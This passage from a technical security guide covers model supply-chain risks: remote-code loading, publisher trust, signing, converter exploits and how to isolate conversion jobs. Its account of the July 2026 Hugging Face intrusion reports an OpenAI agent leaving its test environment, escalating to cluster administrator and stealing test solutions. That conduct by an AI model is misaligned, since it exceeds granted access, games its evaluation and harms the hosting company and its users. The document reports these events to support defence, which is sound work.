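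A model server's start-up options include the remote-code setting, so the organisation should keep start-up commands in a repository where a second person approves changes. The options also affect where models come from. Google Cloud's *Deploy open models with a custom vLLM container* describes a server that downloads from Hugging Face if it has an access token and otherwise looks for the model on its own disk. Leaving out the token therefore restricts the server to local files, although anyone who can edit the deployment can put it back. Start-up options are never enough on their own, because a server's code can turn the remote-code setting on, as LMDeploy's did.

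Build checks, which run automatically when a developer submits code, can search for the setting and for models requested without a commit hash. Unit 42 advises searching for model names too, including in default arguments and comments. These checks mostly help honest developers by catching problems before their code reaches a server. They miss a value that a dependency sets, and they don't run when a developer runs a program on a laptop.

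### Making sure the approved files are the ones that run

Even when all these controls work, a server may load different files from the ones the organisation approved. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes can check each request to start a program and reject it. Whether this check can guarantee that the server loads the approved model depends on how the files reach the server.

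If the organisation has packaged the model as a container image, the request can include the image's hash, so the system fetches exactly that image. But many requests give only an address in cloud storage or on Hugging Face. In KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, a separate component downloads those files after the check has finished, and the files at that address may have changed by then. Only that component can compare the downloaded files with an approved hash.

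Kliukovkin has proposed that comparison to the KServe project, which was still reviewing it in July 2026. Every new copy of a server would have to hash the whole model, which could have made the comparison impractical, so Kliukovkin timed it with 140 GB of data, about the size of a 70-billion-weight model. A plain download took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived made no noticeable difference. Hashing it afterwards took the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the machine had to read everything from disk a second time. The tests used one machine and nearby storage, so other set-ups will give different times, but hashing after the download requires that second read for any model too large to stay in memory.

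The proposal also requires that the server not start if the signature is missing or the check crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. The same attacker can use this rule to keep servers offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome. A milder mode, meant to help organisations move existing systems over, starts the server and reports the problem. Kliukovkin warns against treating this mode as protection.

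Packaging models as images can make new servers start faster, which may persuade teams with little interest in security. Once a machine had the 140 GB image, a new server on it gave its first answer in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the files again. The first load took about twice as long as a plain download.

### What cloud services and governments require

Cloud companies face the same decision for thousands of customers, and some publish their rules. Exoscale, a European provider, allows custom code only from certain publishers. Its *Trusted model providers* names 19 Hugging Face organisations, including OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA. A customer who tries to deploy custom code from any other publisher gets an error and can open a support ticket to request a review. Exoscale then considers security, licensing, operations and compatibility, and may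 refuse.

AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* limits imports into Amazon Bedrock to a closed list of model families, with weights in safetensors and tokenizers from a list of 14 classes. A model that fits these lists needs no Python from its publisher. The tokenizer list matters because Checkmarx showed that an attacker can put harmful code in the tokenizer of an otherwise valid model.

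Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry, offers a collection of models chosen with Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) describes how the two companies inspect each repository and either fix or exclude any model that would need third-party Python at load time. Microsoft then copies the weights once into its own storage, so customers' deployments need no connection to Hugging Face. This is close to the eight-step procedure, with a supplier running it for the customer. However, the published criteria for adding a model are less strict. Hugging Face allows custom code if someone has checked it manually or if it comes from "an already verified organization", and the second condition relies on who published the code rather than on a review of it.

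Google's rules are looser. Google Cloud tests the Hugging Face models it lists but does not guarantee that they contain no malicious code, and it tells customers to do their own checks before production use. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* limits customers' own models to a fixed list of base models, but allows .bin files as well as safetensors. PyTorch's pickle weights usually have the .bin extension, so an organisation that wants step 4 must apply it before uploading.

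| Service | Custom model code | Weight formats |
|---|---|---|
| Exoscale | From 19 named publishers | No rule given |
| Amazon Bedrock import | Not among the files it asks for | safetensors |
| Hugging Face collection on Azure | After a manual check, or from a verified organisation | safetensors |
| Google custom-weights import | Not among the files it asks for | safetensors or .bin |

Governments have so far given advice, including joint guidance issued on 6 March 2026 by security agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. NCSC New Zealand's copy, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, recommends formats that can't execute code, and a registry of specific model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, with new checks for each new version. The agencies add that safer formats rarely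 have significant downsides. That is fair for new models, most of which already come as safetensors, but less true of older ones, some of which PyTorch's weights-only mode refuses to load.

### Trusting a publisher by name

Exoscale's list and the Azure exception both rely on who wrote the code instead of a review of it. The main argument for this is speed. Microsoft (2025) promised to offer new models from top providers in its catalogue on the day they appeared on Hugging Face, and a team that reads thousands of lines of code first can't match that. Large publishers also have security staff and a reputation to lose, and a harmful upload to a famous account would probably attract attention quickly.

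A list of exact names also works well against imitation, because a lookalike fools a person much more easily than a text comparison. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on a campaign, uncovered by Pluto Security in autumn 2026, in which seven accounts published 31 repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Anyone who loaded one with the remote-code setting on got a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The most popular repository, from the account MENXIANGYU, contained no model, and Hugging Face's scanners did not detect it. Exoscale's list would have blocked it, because the list contains "qwen" but not MENXIANGYU.

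A model's name no longer reliably identifies its publisher once control of the account changes. Siddiq and colleagues describe the theft of a trusted publisher's account, and Unit 42 showed that an attacker may be able to take over a publisher's name without stealing an account. Its researchers looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered after the publisher had deleted its Hugging Face account. They registered abandoned account names and uploaded test models under the old model names. When they deployed these models, their code ran on both companies' machines. Users can notice a deleted account because the model stops downloading. If a model has been transferred to a new owner, however, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so downloads continue normally until someone registers that name and the redirect stops working. Since Unit 42's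 report in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocked their deployment.

A publisher's name is a reasonable way to decide which models to review first, but it is a poor reason to skip the review. Approving a publisher also approves everything its account uploads later, including anything uploaded by someone who steals the account. An organisation that accepts code from a short list of publishers should still pin each model to a commit, so that a stolen account affects only new requests. It can also wait a few days before admitting a new commit, since someone else may find a problem first. The evidence for waiting is mixed. Hugging Face removed one large fake within a day in May 2026, but the Qwen2 campaign began in September, and a copy of its main repository was still online at the end of October.

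### What popularity proves

The fake removed in May was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied an OpenAI release and topped Hugging Face's trending list, though its publisher had no connection to OpenAI. It received roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or nearly four a second. HiddenLayer also found signs that the likes were faked. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

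Downloads and likes are easy to fake, because a program can request the same file repeatedly and an attacker can create accounts in bulk. Even genuine downloads are almost no evidence of safety, since most people who download a model never examine its code. A sudden rise in popularity is a reason for more suspicion. Popularity can still help to decide which models to review. Google adds popular models to its catalogue automatically, and Microsoft and Hugging Face begin their selection with trending ones, so an attacker who fakes popularity can get a repository into the queue. The later checks therefore must not rely on the ranking.

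The fake's README told users to download the folder and run a script. The script began with decoy code that looked like a normal model loader, then fetched its real instructions from a public website through a function named as if it verified a checksum. A rule that checked only the configuration for custom model code could have missed this, but step 2 would have held the repository because of its unexpected scripts. Pinning a commit would not have protected anyone who ran the script, because the attacker could change the instructions on the website without touching the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from 24 April with a nearly identical script under another account, so the attackers had been active for about two weeks before the fake that drew attention.

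### What a signature adds

Model signing is meant to let users verify a model with software instead of trusting a name. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature, so verification fails if any file has changed.

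Publishers can sign models with their own key, a certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account. With Sigstore, the user states which account should have signed the model and which company vouches for that account, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google has tried the method on Kaggle, its site for data scientists. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity and recorded the event in a public log.

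According to the case study, if models were signed at upload, users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. This holds only if they check whose signature it is. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their fake as Open-OSS. Signing at upload also doesn't protect against a stolen account, because the thief's uploads would get the owner's signature.

Kliukovkin points out that a signature proves who released the files, but not that they are the expected model or version. An attacker who controls the storage could replace the current version with an old one that has a known flaw, or with a different model from the same publisher, and the signature would still be valid. The organisation's policy should therefore name the expected model and version as well as the signer.

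Signatures also cover only the files that the publisher included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrated an attack through templates and other supporting files, which publishers commonly leave unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing and checking the whole release would have prevented it. Quantising a model also changes its weights and their hashes, so the publisher's signature no longer applies to the quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026) is about this problem.

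An organisation can avoid most of these limits by signing models itself. At step 7, the intake service signs the complete folder it has approved, including the template and any converted weights, and servers accept only that signature. A publisher's signature is then useful extra evidence but not required. A signature doesn't show that the model was harmless in the first place. The joint guidance likewise notes that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

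### What refusal costs

Only 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories appear to offer custom code, but they include some of the newest and strongest models. Banning them outright will push people towards using personal laptops and accounts. The organisation therefore needs an alternative to a ban, and there are four main ones.

Waiting for native support takes the least work but the most time. Transformers gained a DeepSeek-V3 class after 91 days. Cloud services can add further delay. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and AWS announced support for them that November in *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025). The wait has shortened for models whose publishers contribute code to Transformers before release. Hugging Face says that two popular servers, vLLM and SGLang, can run any model in Transformers, so such a model can reach Microsoft's platform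 on the day it is released.

Reimplementing the architecture means writing a new version from the published description or the publisher's code, and using it with the original weights. The organisation then runs only Python that its own staff wrote. But the staff must understand the original thoroughly and run it somewhere to confirm that both versions give the same answers. This makes sense for a company that plans to rely on a model for years, or for a small model whose unusual part is a few dozen lines long.

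A reviewed internal copy takes less work and suits most serious uses. For DeepSeek-OCR-2, the first reading would take about 15 hours, and each update would take much less because the reviewer reads only the changes. The work per project falls if several teams use the model or if its code is mostly copied from code a reviewer has already approved.

Running the model in isolation without a review is the quickest option. The code runs on a machine that holds no credentials and can't contact anything outside. With test data, this is a good way to find out whether a model is worth a 15-hour review. It is less suitable for real work, because the unreviewed code processes every question users ask and produces every answer they receive. An ordinary container may also be too weak to isolate the code. Antipov reports that the attacker in the Qwen2 campaign later published a version with a script that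 could escape from a container and take over the server.

| Option | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for native support | Weeks or months of delay | Models that nobody needs yet |
| Reimplement the architecture | Skilled engineering time | Long-term use, or small changes to a known design |
| Keep a reviewed copy | Hours or days of reading, then updates | Most production use |
| Run it isolated, without review | A separate machine and restricted data | Trials |

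### Exceptions

Some requests won't fit any of these options, such as one from a researcher who needs to reproduce a result today with an old pickle file. A narrow written exception is better than a quiet workaround. It should name one commit, one person responsible, the machines where the model may run and the date permission ends. Exoscale's request form is a reasonable starting point, since it asks for the model's address, the intended use and any extra packages the code needs.

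People should not be able to grant themselves exceptions. In Kliukovkin's design, each team can have its own policy, but only someone with permissions over the whole cluster can relax it. Otherwise, a team in a hurry could turn off its own protection unnoticed. The intake service can enforce an exception's end date by removing the model from the registry on that date, so that continued use requires a new decision. If several teams keep asking for exceptions for the same model, the organisation should review the model's code once and admit it properly.

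## How conversion and processing jobs have been compromised

A conversion job has to open an unsafe file to make a safe copy, so it takes on the risk that later users of the copy avoid. The job often also holds a credential to publish its result. A strict admission rule increases the job's risk, because the files an organisation refuses to load directly are the ones it sends for conversion.

Jobs that process uploaded datasets carry the same risk because they automatically open strangers' files. Researchers twice found ways to run their own code in Hugging Face's conversion software, and in July 2026 an intruder broke into the company's systems through a dataset-processing worker.

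### The safetensors conversion service

To move its users away from pickle, Hugging Face built a public web page that converted models to safetensors. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, a visitor could enter the name of any public repository, including one that belonged to somebody else. The service downloaded the repository's PyTorch weights, wrote a safetensors copy and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. These pull requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

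The service ran a script called convert.py from the safetensors project, and auditors had already found a weakness in it. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine safetensors in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings from two person-weeks of work, none rated high severity. One was that convert.py opened pickle files with PyTorch's ordinary load function without turning on weights-only mode, so a hostile model could run code during its own conversion. The script's documentation correctly described the new file as safe because nobody could put code into it, but did not warn of the risk to the machine that opened the old file.

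Dahlgren and colleagues rated the attack as easy but left its severity undetermined, because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers or how it protected them. They recommended adding a warning to the documentation in the short term, and either turning on weights-only mode or deleting the script in the long term. Hugging Face seems to have added a warning but kept the unrestricted loading. By February 2024, command-line users had to dismiss a safety message before running the script, but the web service used the same loading code without asking for confirmation.

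Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer started with a private copy of the service. They added an instruction to an ordinary image-recognition model to print one short word, and the word appeared. The conversion then failed because the script stopped if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But their code was already running in the same program before the check, so it could replace the check with a function that raised no error.

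They then submitted an altered model to the live service, which converted it and opened a pull request as usual. They also got the service to send a request to a web address they controlled, which showed that a stranger's code could run on Hugging Face's converter and connect to outside servers.

That code could read the bot's access token, because the program that opened the untrusted file also opened the pull request and kept the token in an environment variable. The researchers did not take the token, but an attacker who did could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

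Owners would have had little reason to refuse such a change, because they would have seen an official account offering a safer copy of weights they already had. An attacker could have added a backdoor or replaced the model altogether, and nobody can check weights by eye. A program can compare the two files tensor by tensor, but it has to open the pickle file too, so it needs the same protection as a converter.

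HiddenLayer also tested whether an attacker could stay in the service after their conversion finished. The researchers built a similar application in their own Space, Hugging Face's hosting for small programs, replaced one of its functions, and found that the replacement still worked after they reloaded the page. If the real service kept running between visitors, an attacker could have replaced the function that saves converted files and altered every model submitted afterwards. The attacker could also have stolen the token of anyone converting a private repository, gaining access to all of that user's private models and datasets. The researchers demonstrated this persistence only in their imitation. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) describes the tests as running on a local version instead of the live service, which fits the first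 experiments. By HiddenLayer's own account, however, both a pull request and the outside web request happened on the live system.

SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by the time HiddenLayer published its findings on 21 February 2024. Organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google had accepted the bot's pull request to one image model but rejected someone else's change to that model's README. People had downloaded the model 3,836,972 times in the previous month. HiddenLayer also found that, among the ten most downloaded models from each company, those where the company had accepted the bot's change had a combined 16,342,855 downloads in a month.

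These figures measure how widely people trusted the bot, not how much harm it caused. As far as anyone knows, the contributions were ordinary conversions. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model, but it asked whether someone had already used the method and advised owners to check their weights. The published evidence can't settle that question.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. Neither HiddenLayer's account nor Security Boulevard's report includes a reply from Hugging Face or explains when or how the company fixed the service.

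Hugging Face ran the converter in a container, and HiddenLayer accepted that most of the risk therefore fell on the site's users rather than the company. The container protected the machine outside it, but the token, the internet connection and other people's conversions were all inside, where the hostile code could reach them.

Weights-only mode would have blocked the files HiddenLayer used, but in 2024 it still had the flaw that PyTorch fixed in version 2.6. A service that had fully followed the audit's long-term advice would still have opened files in the process that held its token.

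The audit also examined the format that the converter writes. In the version that Dahlgren and colleagues tested, a file remained valid if someone added data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to build a file that one program read as a safetensors model and another read as a different model in a different format. The format no longer permits extra data. The auditors also raised the problem of headers that list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's own library rejected such a file, but an independent Python reader accepted it, and other JSON readers differ in which of the two entries they keep. An organisation that checks converted files with one program and serves them with another could therefore approve one set of weights and run a different set, unless both programs use the same reader.

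A converter's own dependencies add to the risk, and converters tend to have many because they have to read many formats. The auditors listed fifteen Python dependencies for the safetensors project, eleven of which had no version requirement. One of these was PaddlePaddle, a framework for building models, and every version except the latest at the time had a critical code-execution flaw.

### Text that ran as code in Transformers

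Transformers includes scripts that convert models trained with other research software. In three of them, for the speech models SEW, SEW-D and HuBERT, a function called convert_config executed text from the original checkpoint as Python code without checking it. Converting a malicious checkpoint therefore ran the attacker's code with the user's permissions. The flaws are CVE-2025-14926, CVE-2025-14927 and CVE-2025-14928.

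Unlike in the safetensors service flaw, the dangerous part here is only a string. Pickle scanners and restricted loaders check function calls, so the string should pass, and it becomes dangerous only when the conversion script runs it. The same text in a safetensors file's accompanying configuration would be just as harmful if a script ran it. Loading a finished model does not trigger the flaw, since the victim has to run a conversion.

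Peter Girnus and Brandon Niemczyk found the SEW flaw for the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that reports vulnerabilities to software makers. According to ZDI's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), ZDI sent its report to an outside bug-bounty programme on 14 October 2025 and asked for an update on 11 November. The next day the vendor rejected the report and closed the case. ZDI gave notice on 12 December that it would publish the flaw, and did so on 18 December, 65 days after reporting it. The advisory gives no reason for the rejection. ZDI's only advice to users was to restrict their use of the product.

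Whether a converter like this deserves a fix depends on who is expected to run it. Such scripts begin as one-off tools for researchers converting their own checkpoints, who have no reason to attack themselves, so a maintainer could argue that no fix is needed. But people also convert checkpoints they have downloaded, and they can't tell from a conversion function's name or purpose that it executes the file's contents.

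Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14926* rates the severity of the SEW flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the CVE record rates it 7.8. Red Hat classifies the attack as network-based and the CVE record classifies it as local, although both describe a person obtaining a file and converting it. Red Hat says the damage may be limited because an attacker has to persuade someone to process the file and because people rarely convert models from an administrator's account. Both reasons are weaker for an automated service, because a conversion worker processes whatever users submit, without anyone having to be persuaded, and its ordinary account may hold the credential an attacker wants.

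Red Hat recommends an isolated sandbox for people who can't avoid untrusted checkpoints. It also suggests converting only files that come from trusted repositories or have verified integrity, though an integrity check doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

None of the public records lists a version of Transformers that fixes these flaws, and the records differ on which versions are affected. GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-216* (2025) covers the HuBERT flaw, as does OSV's *CVE-2025-14928* (2025). GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-214* (2025) covers the SEW flaw, and Red Hat (2025) tracks the SEW-D flaw in its bug database.

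| Record | Model | Last changed | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCVE | SEW | 20 May 2026 | Up to 5.9.0 | None named |
| Red Hat | SEW-D | 15 August 2026 | Unspecified, status "new" | None named |
| GCVE | HuBERT | 20 May 2026 | 0.1 to 5.9.0 | None named |
| OSV | HuBERT | 12 August 2026 | 4.57.0 only | None named |

GCVE's long list looks like a default rather than the result of testing each release. It includes versions from 2019, two years before researchers published HuBERT, and it probably ends at 5.9.0 because that was the newest release when the record changed. OSV's single version is probably the one that ZDI tested. Transformers had reached 5.22.2 by November 2026, and neither record helps someone who runs that version. Hugging Face may have changed or removed the scripts without any database recording it. It is sensible to treat all three conversions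 as able to run code until someone has read the function in the installed version.

### What a converter allows by default

A converter's behaviour depends partly on the libraries it uses. The convert.py script that Trail of Bits audited did not specify weights-only mode, so the same line of code would open a pickle file without restrictions on PyTorch 2.5 and with them on 2.6 or later. Running the unchanged script in an old container image with an earlier PyTorch version is enough to bring the danger back.

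Restricted loading also causes more trouble for converters than for most programs. The models people most need to convert are old ones that exist only as pickle files, and weights-only mode refuses some of the popular ones. A developer whose converter keeps rejecting models will feel pressure to switch the mode off, as the makers of some libraries have done. Someone running a conversion job should check whether the converter's source turns it off before relying on PyTorch's default.

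The remote-code setting is a separate choice, and LMDeploy's quantising functions always turned it on until version 0.13.0. Developers of such tools have a reason to turn it on, because the tool must build a model before compressing it, and a model with its own architecture won't load with the setting off.

The same choice about remote code applies to programs that write GGUF files, because they have to read the tokenizer as well as the weights. If a converter loads the tokenizer through Transformers with the remote-code setting on, it runs any Python the publisher supplied for the tokenizer. The setting may differ between converters, because each project sets it in its own code, perhaps differently for different models, and can change it in any release.

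The person responsible for a conversion job has to check whether the exact converter version installed runs custom model code, by reading the source or converting a harmless test model, and repeat the check after every upgrade. They should assume that an unchecked converter does run such code.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's workers read the datasets people upload, and a configuration file in each dataset helps determine what they load and how. These workers ran in the company's production Kubernetes cluster. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had left a test environment used hostile dataset configurations to get from one of these workers into the company's internal systems.

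Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the timeline's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints, investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry into production to 11 July and notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its infrastructure.

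The attacker got in through two weaknesses in the same data loader. The first involved HDF5, a scientific data format that lets a file refer to numbers stored in a separate file. The attacker's dataset referred to files on the worker's disk, and the loader read them and returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the attacker the worker's source code and its environment variables, including secrets and tokens. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, explains that Hugging Face restricted the web addresses from which a dataset could load data but did not restrict local paths.

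The attacker had not yet run any code on the worker. The second weakness made that possible, because the loader evaluated a Jinja template from the dataset's configuration without adequate restrictions. The template let the agent run any Python it chose inside a production pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. SGLang made the same kind of mistake with chat templates.

Hugging Face's two accounts differ on how the attacker got in. The 16 July account describes a dataset loader that ran remote code, together with the template flaw, and does not mention reading local files. The later account deserves more weight because investigators had by then reconstructed the agent's actions from its own logs and matched them to the company's logs. The difference matters to defenders because a control that only blocks strangers' code would have stopped the template attack, but the worker's secrets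 would already have leaked through a file read.

The agent then relied mostly on existing permissions. It queried the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that supplies a machine's credentials to programs running on it. Those credentials let it act as the node (the machine hosting the worker) and request new tokens for other services. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that an existing rule also let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. By 19:53 UTC on 11 July, according to noze, the agent had created a pod with access to the node's entire disk, which gave it full control of that machine. It spread to eleven nodes.

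The agent also read the cluster's stored secrets. According to trackr.live, one secret held 136 keys, including a key to the company's private network and a credential for an internal connector that several clusters shared. At 21:23 the agent used the network key to join the node to the private network, and the next day it could reach 181 enrolled devices. The connector credential was more damaging because a provisioning error had put the connector's account in the Kubernetes group system:masters, whose members have unlimited rights. At 22:43, less than three hours after creating its privileged pod, the agent used the credential to become administrator of two clusters within one second.

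The agent also obtained two credentials that let it go beyond the clusters. One was a signing key, with which it could create valid identity tokens instead of stealing them. The other was a token with write access to the company's source code, and the agent opened a pull request to test the automated build system. Hugging Face later reviewed its repositories and found no unauthorised commits, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints.

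Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the escalation into twelve steps. In ten, the agent read a credential or other information already within reach, and in the other two it created a token from something it had read. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the details from noze and trackr.live support it. The two loader flaws let the agent in, and the shared connector, the readable signing key and the network key determined how far it could go. A different flaw in the same worker would have given the agent access to the same connector and keys.

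The agent's speed made these ordinary mistakes more damaging. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, records 17,613 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds over the whole campaign. On 11 July alone, the agent took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. A human intruder might have given up after a few hundred failures or stopped to sleep, whereas an agent can keep trying new approaches until one works.

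Security tools produced warnings during the attack, but noze reports that nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. According to Hugging Face's first account, AI-assisted monitoring eventually connected the signals. The traffic was also hard to recognise because the agent stored stolen data and passed on instructions through public services, including Hugging Face datasets, instead of setting up its own server. It sent the results of commands run inside the pod through Hugging Face's own interface, which a dataset worker would be expected to contact. Much of this material was encoded in the logs, so a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators had to reproduce the agent's encoding to find the rest.

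The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agent had accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions for the kind of security test the agent was taking, and Hugging Face believes the agent broke in to steal those solutions. The agent also read operational records of search queries on the dataset server and an internal database. Hugging Face reports no effect on other customers' models, datasets or Spaces, and network records led it to rule out bulk copying of the database. But the agent had gained administrator rights and write access to source code, and an attacker with a different aim could have used the same access to alter models that millions of people download.

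This account comes almost entirely from Hugging Face. The company has published unusual detail, which outsiders can check for consistency, and brought in outside forensic specialists. But noze points out that no independent investigation had confirmed the findings when the timeline appeared.

Hugging Face closed both routes into the loader, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. It also blocked all pods in the cluster from reaching the metadata service, and changed its alerts so that staff are notified of serious signals within minutes on any day of the week.

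### What the workers could reach

The safetensors service only had to read one model and propose one change, the Transformers scripts to read one checkpoint and write another, and the dataset worker to read a dataset and store the processed result. The table lists the access each job had beyond what its task required. The Transformers scripts' access depends on the account that runs them, so their entry describes an ordinary user's machine.

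| Job | What it could reach without needing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors conversion service, 2024 | Any address on the internet | The live service contacted the researchers' server |
| | A token for proposing changes to any repository | The researchers left it alone |
| | Later users' conversions, and their tokens for private repositories | The researchers demonstrated persistence in an imitation only |
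| Transformers conversion scripts, 2025 | The user's other files, saved keys and network connections | The advisories record a flaw but no attack |
| Hugging Face dataset worker, 2026 | Files on its own disk, including its source code and secrets | The agent read them through a dataset |
| | The cloud metadata service | The agent took on the identity of the node |
| | Permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster | The agent took full control of a node and spread to eleven |
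| | Stored secrets, including a shared administrator credential, a signing key and a network key | The agent became administrator of two clusters, created its own tokens and could reach 181 devices |
| | A token with write access to source code | The agent opened a pull request, and Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits |

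## How to isolate a conversion job

A conversion job downloads a model file from a stranger, converts it and uses a credential to publish the result. Hugging Face's safetensors service did all of this in one program, so code in a malicious model could use the network and the credential too. An organisation can avoid this by opening the file in a separate stage that has no network access or credentials. The stages that download the file and publish the result never open it in a way that could run its code.

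### Five stages

Each stage runs under its own account, which has no permissions beyond those in the table.

| Stage | Input | Output | Permissions | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Repository name and commit hash | The original files and their SHA-256 hashes | Can contact the hosting site and write to an intake store | Hostile code can't run here, because nothing opens the files |
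| Converter | Read-only copy of the originals | One new file on an empty disk | No network, no credentials | Hostile code runs with nothing to steal and nowhere to send it |
| Quarantine store | The converter's new file | The same file, which no later job can change | Readable only by the validator and publisher | Production can't load an unchecked file |
| Validator | The new file, the originals and their hashes | A pass or fail, with the new file's hash | Read-only access, no network | Altered or malformed weights |
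| Publisher | The new file and the validator's report | A signed copy in the internal registry | Can request signatures and write to the registry | Code in the converter can't publish or sign anything |

The downloader should not even unzip the files, because any program that interprets an attacker's bytes may have a flaw that the attacker can exploit. It calculates the hashes as the data arrives, and the validator later uses them to confirm that it has the same original files. The intake service that enforces the admission rule already fetches files by commit hash, so it can also act as the downloader.

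The converter reads the original files from a read-only disk and writes its result to a second, empty one. Hostile code may have deliberately damaged the second disk's file system, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) of any machine that mounts the disk has to read the damaged data. The result is therefore safer to copy by mounting the disk in another disposable virtual machine, whose only permission is to write one file to that job's folder in the quarantine store.

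Configuration and tokenizer files usually need no conversion, so they can go straight from the intake store to the validator, and the organisation can discard any versions the converter wrote. A GGUF file contains the configuration and tokenizer data, so the validator has to compare the file's metadata, including the chat template, with the originals.

The publisher recalculates the new file's hash and compares it with the one in the validator's report, so it will not sign a file that someone swapped after the check. The signing key should stay in a separate service that signs hashes and never releases the key. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could create its own identity tokens because it could read a signing key.

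Each stage needs its own account, as the credential shared by several clusters in that intrusion shows. The news site Forkast reports that Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own credential. In a conversion system, the downloader's token should not allow publishing, and the publisher's token should not allow fetching from the internet.

### Settings for the converter

The platform should run each conversion job in a new environment and destroy that environment afterwards. Changes that hostile code makes to the converter, like the one that persisted in HiddenLayer's imitation of the conversion service, then affect only the attacker's own model. The environment should start from a fixed image of the converter's software, identified by its hash, so that jobs a month apart run the same code.

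The conversion program should run as an ordinary user instead of root, the account with full rights. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The flaw might have let code escape to the host, the physical machine underneath, but only if the attacker had root rights inside the virtual machine. Hostile code running as an ordinary user would have needed a second flaw to gain those rights.

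The converter must not be able to reach the cloud provider's metadata service. The agent at Hugging Face used that service to get the identity of the machine it was on. The simplest way to block it is to give the converter no network device at all. Kubernetes also puts an access token in each pod by default, and the job's settings should turn this off.

Blocking web traffic alone is not enough, because a program can also send data out through DNS queries, which look up the address behind a site's name. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company Check Point found that the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code blocked web requests but allowed DNS queries. Check Point hid data in the names it looked up and received commands in the replies. OpenAI fixed this on 20 February 2026. An organisation can test its own converter with a harmless program that tries to look up a name, open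 a web page and contact the metadata service. All three attempts should fail, and the test should be repeated after every change to the platform.

Some converters download a tokenizer or configuration file while they run, and they stop with an error if they have no network access. The downloader then has to fetch that file in advance, which takes extra work but also reveals files that no one had reviewed.

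Conversion jobs should run on dedicated nodes, so that any hostile code that escapes its environment reaches a machine with no production programs or credentials.

Limits on time, memory and disk stop a damaged or hostile file from exhausting the machine. For a 14 GB model, reasonable starting limits are 30 minutes, 32 GB of memory and 20 GB of output disk. The memory limit is more than twice the model's size because a simple converter may hold two copies at once. The time limit also restricts how much an attacker can try. On its busiest day, the agent at Hugging Face took an action every 11 seconds, which would allow about 160 actions in 30 minutes. Without a network, the attacker would also have to write them all into the file beforehand.

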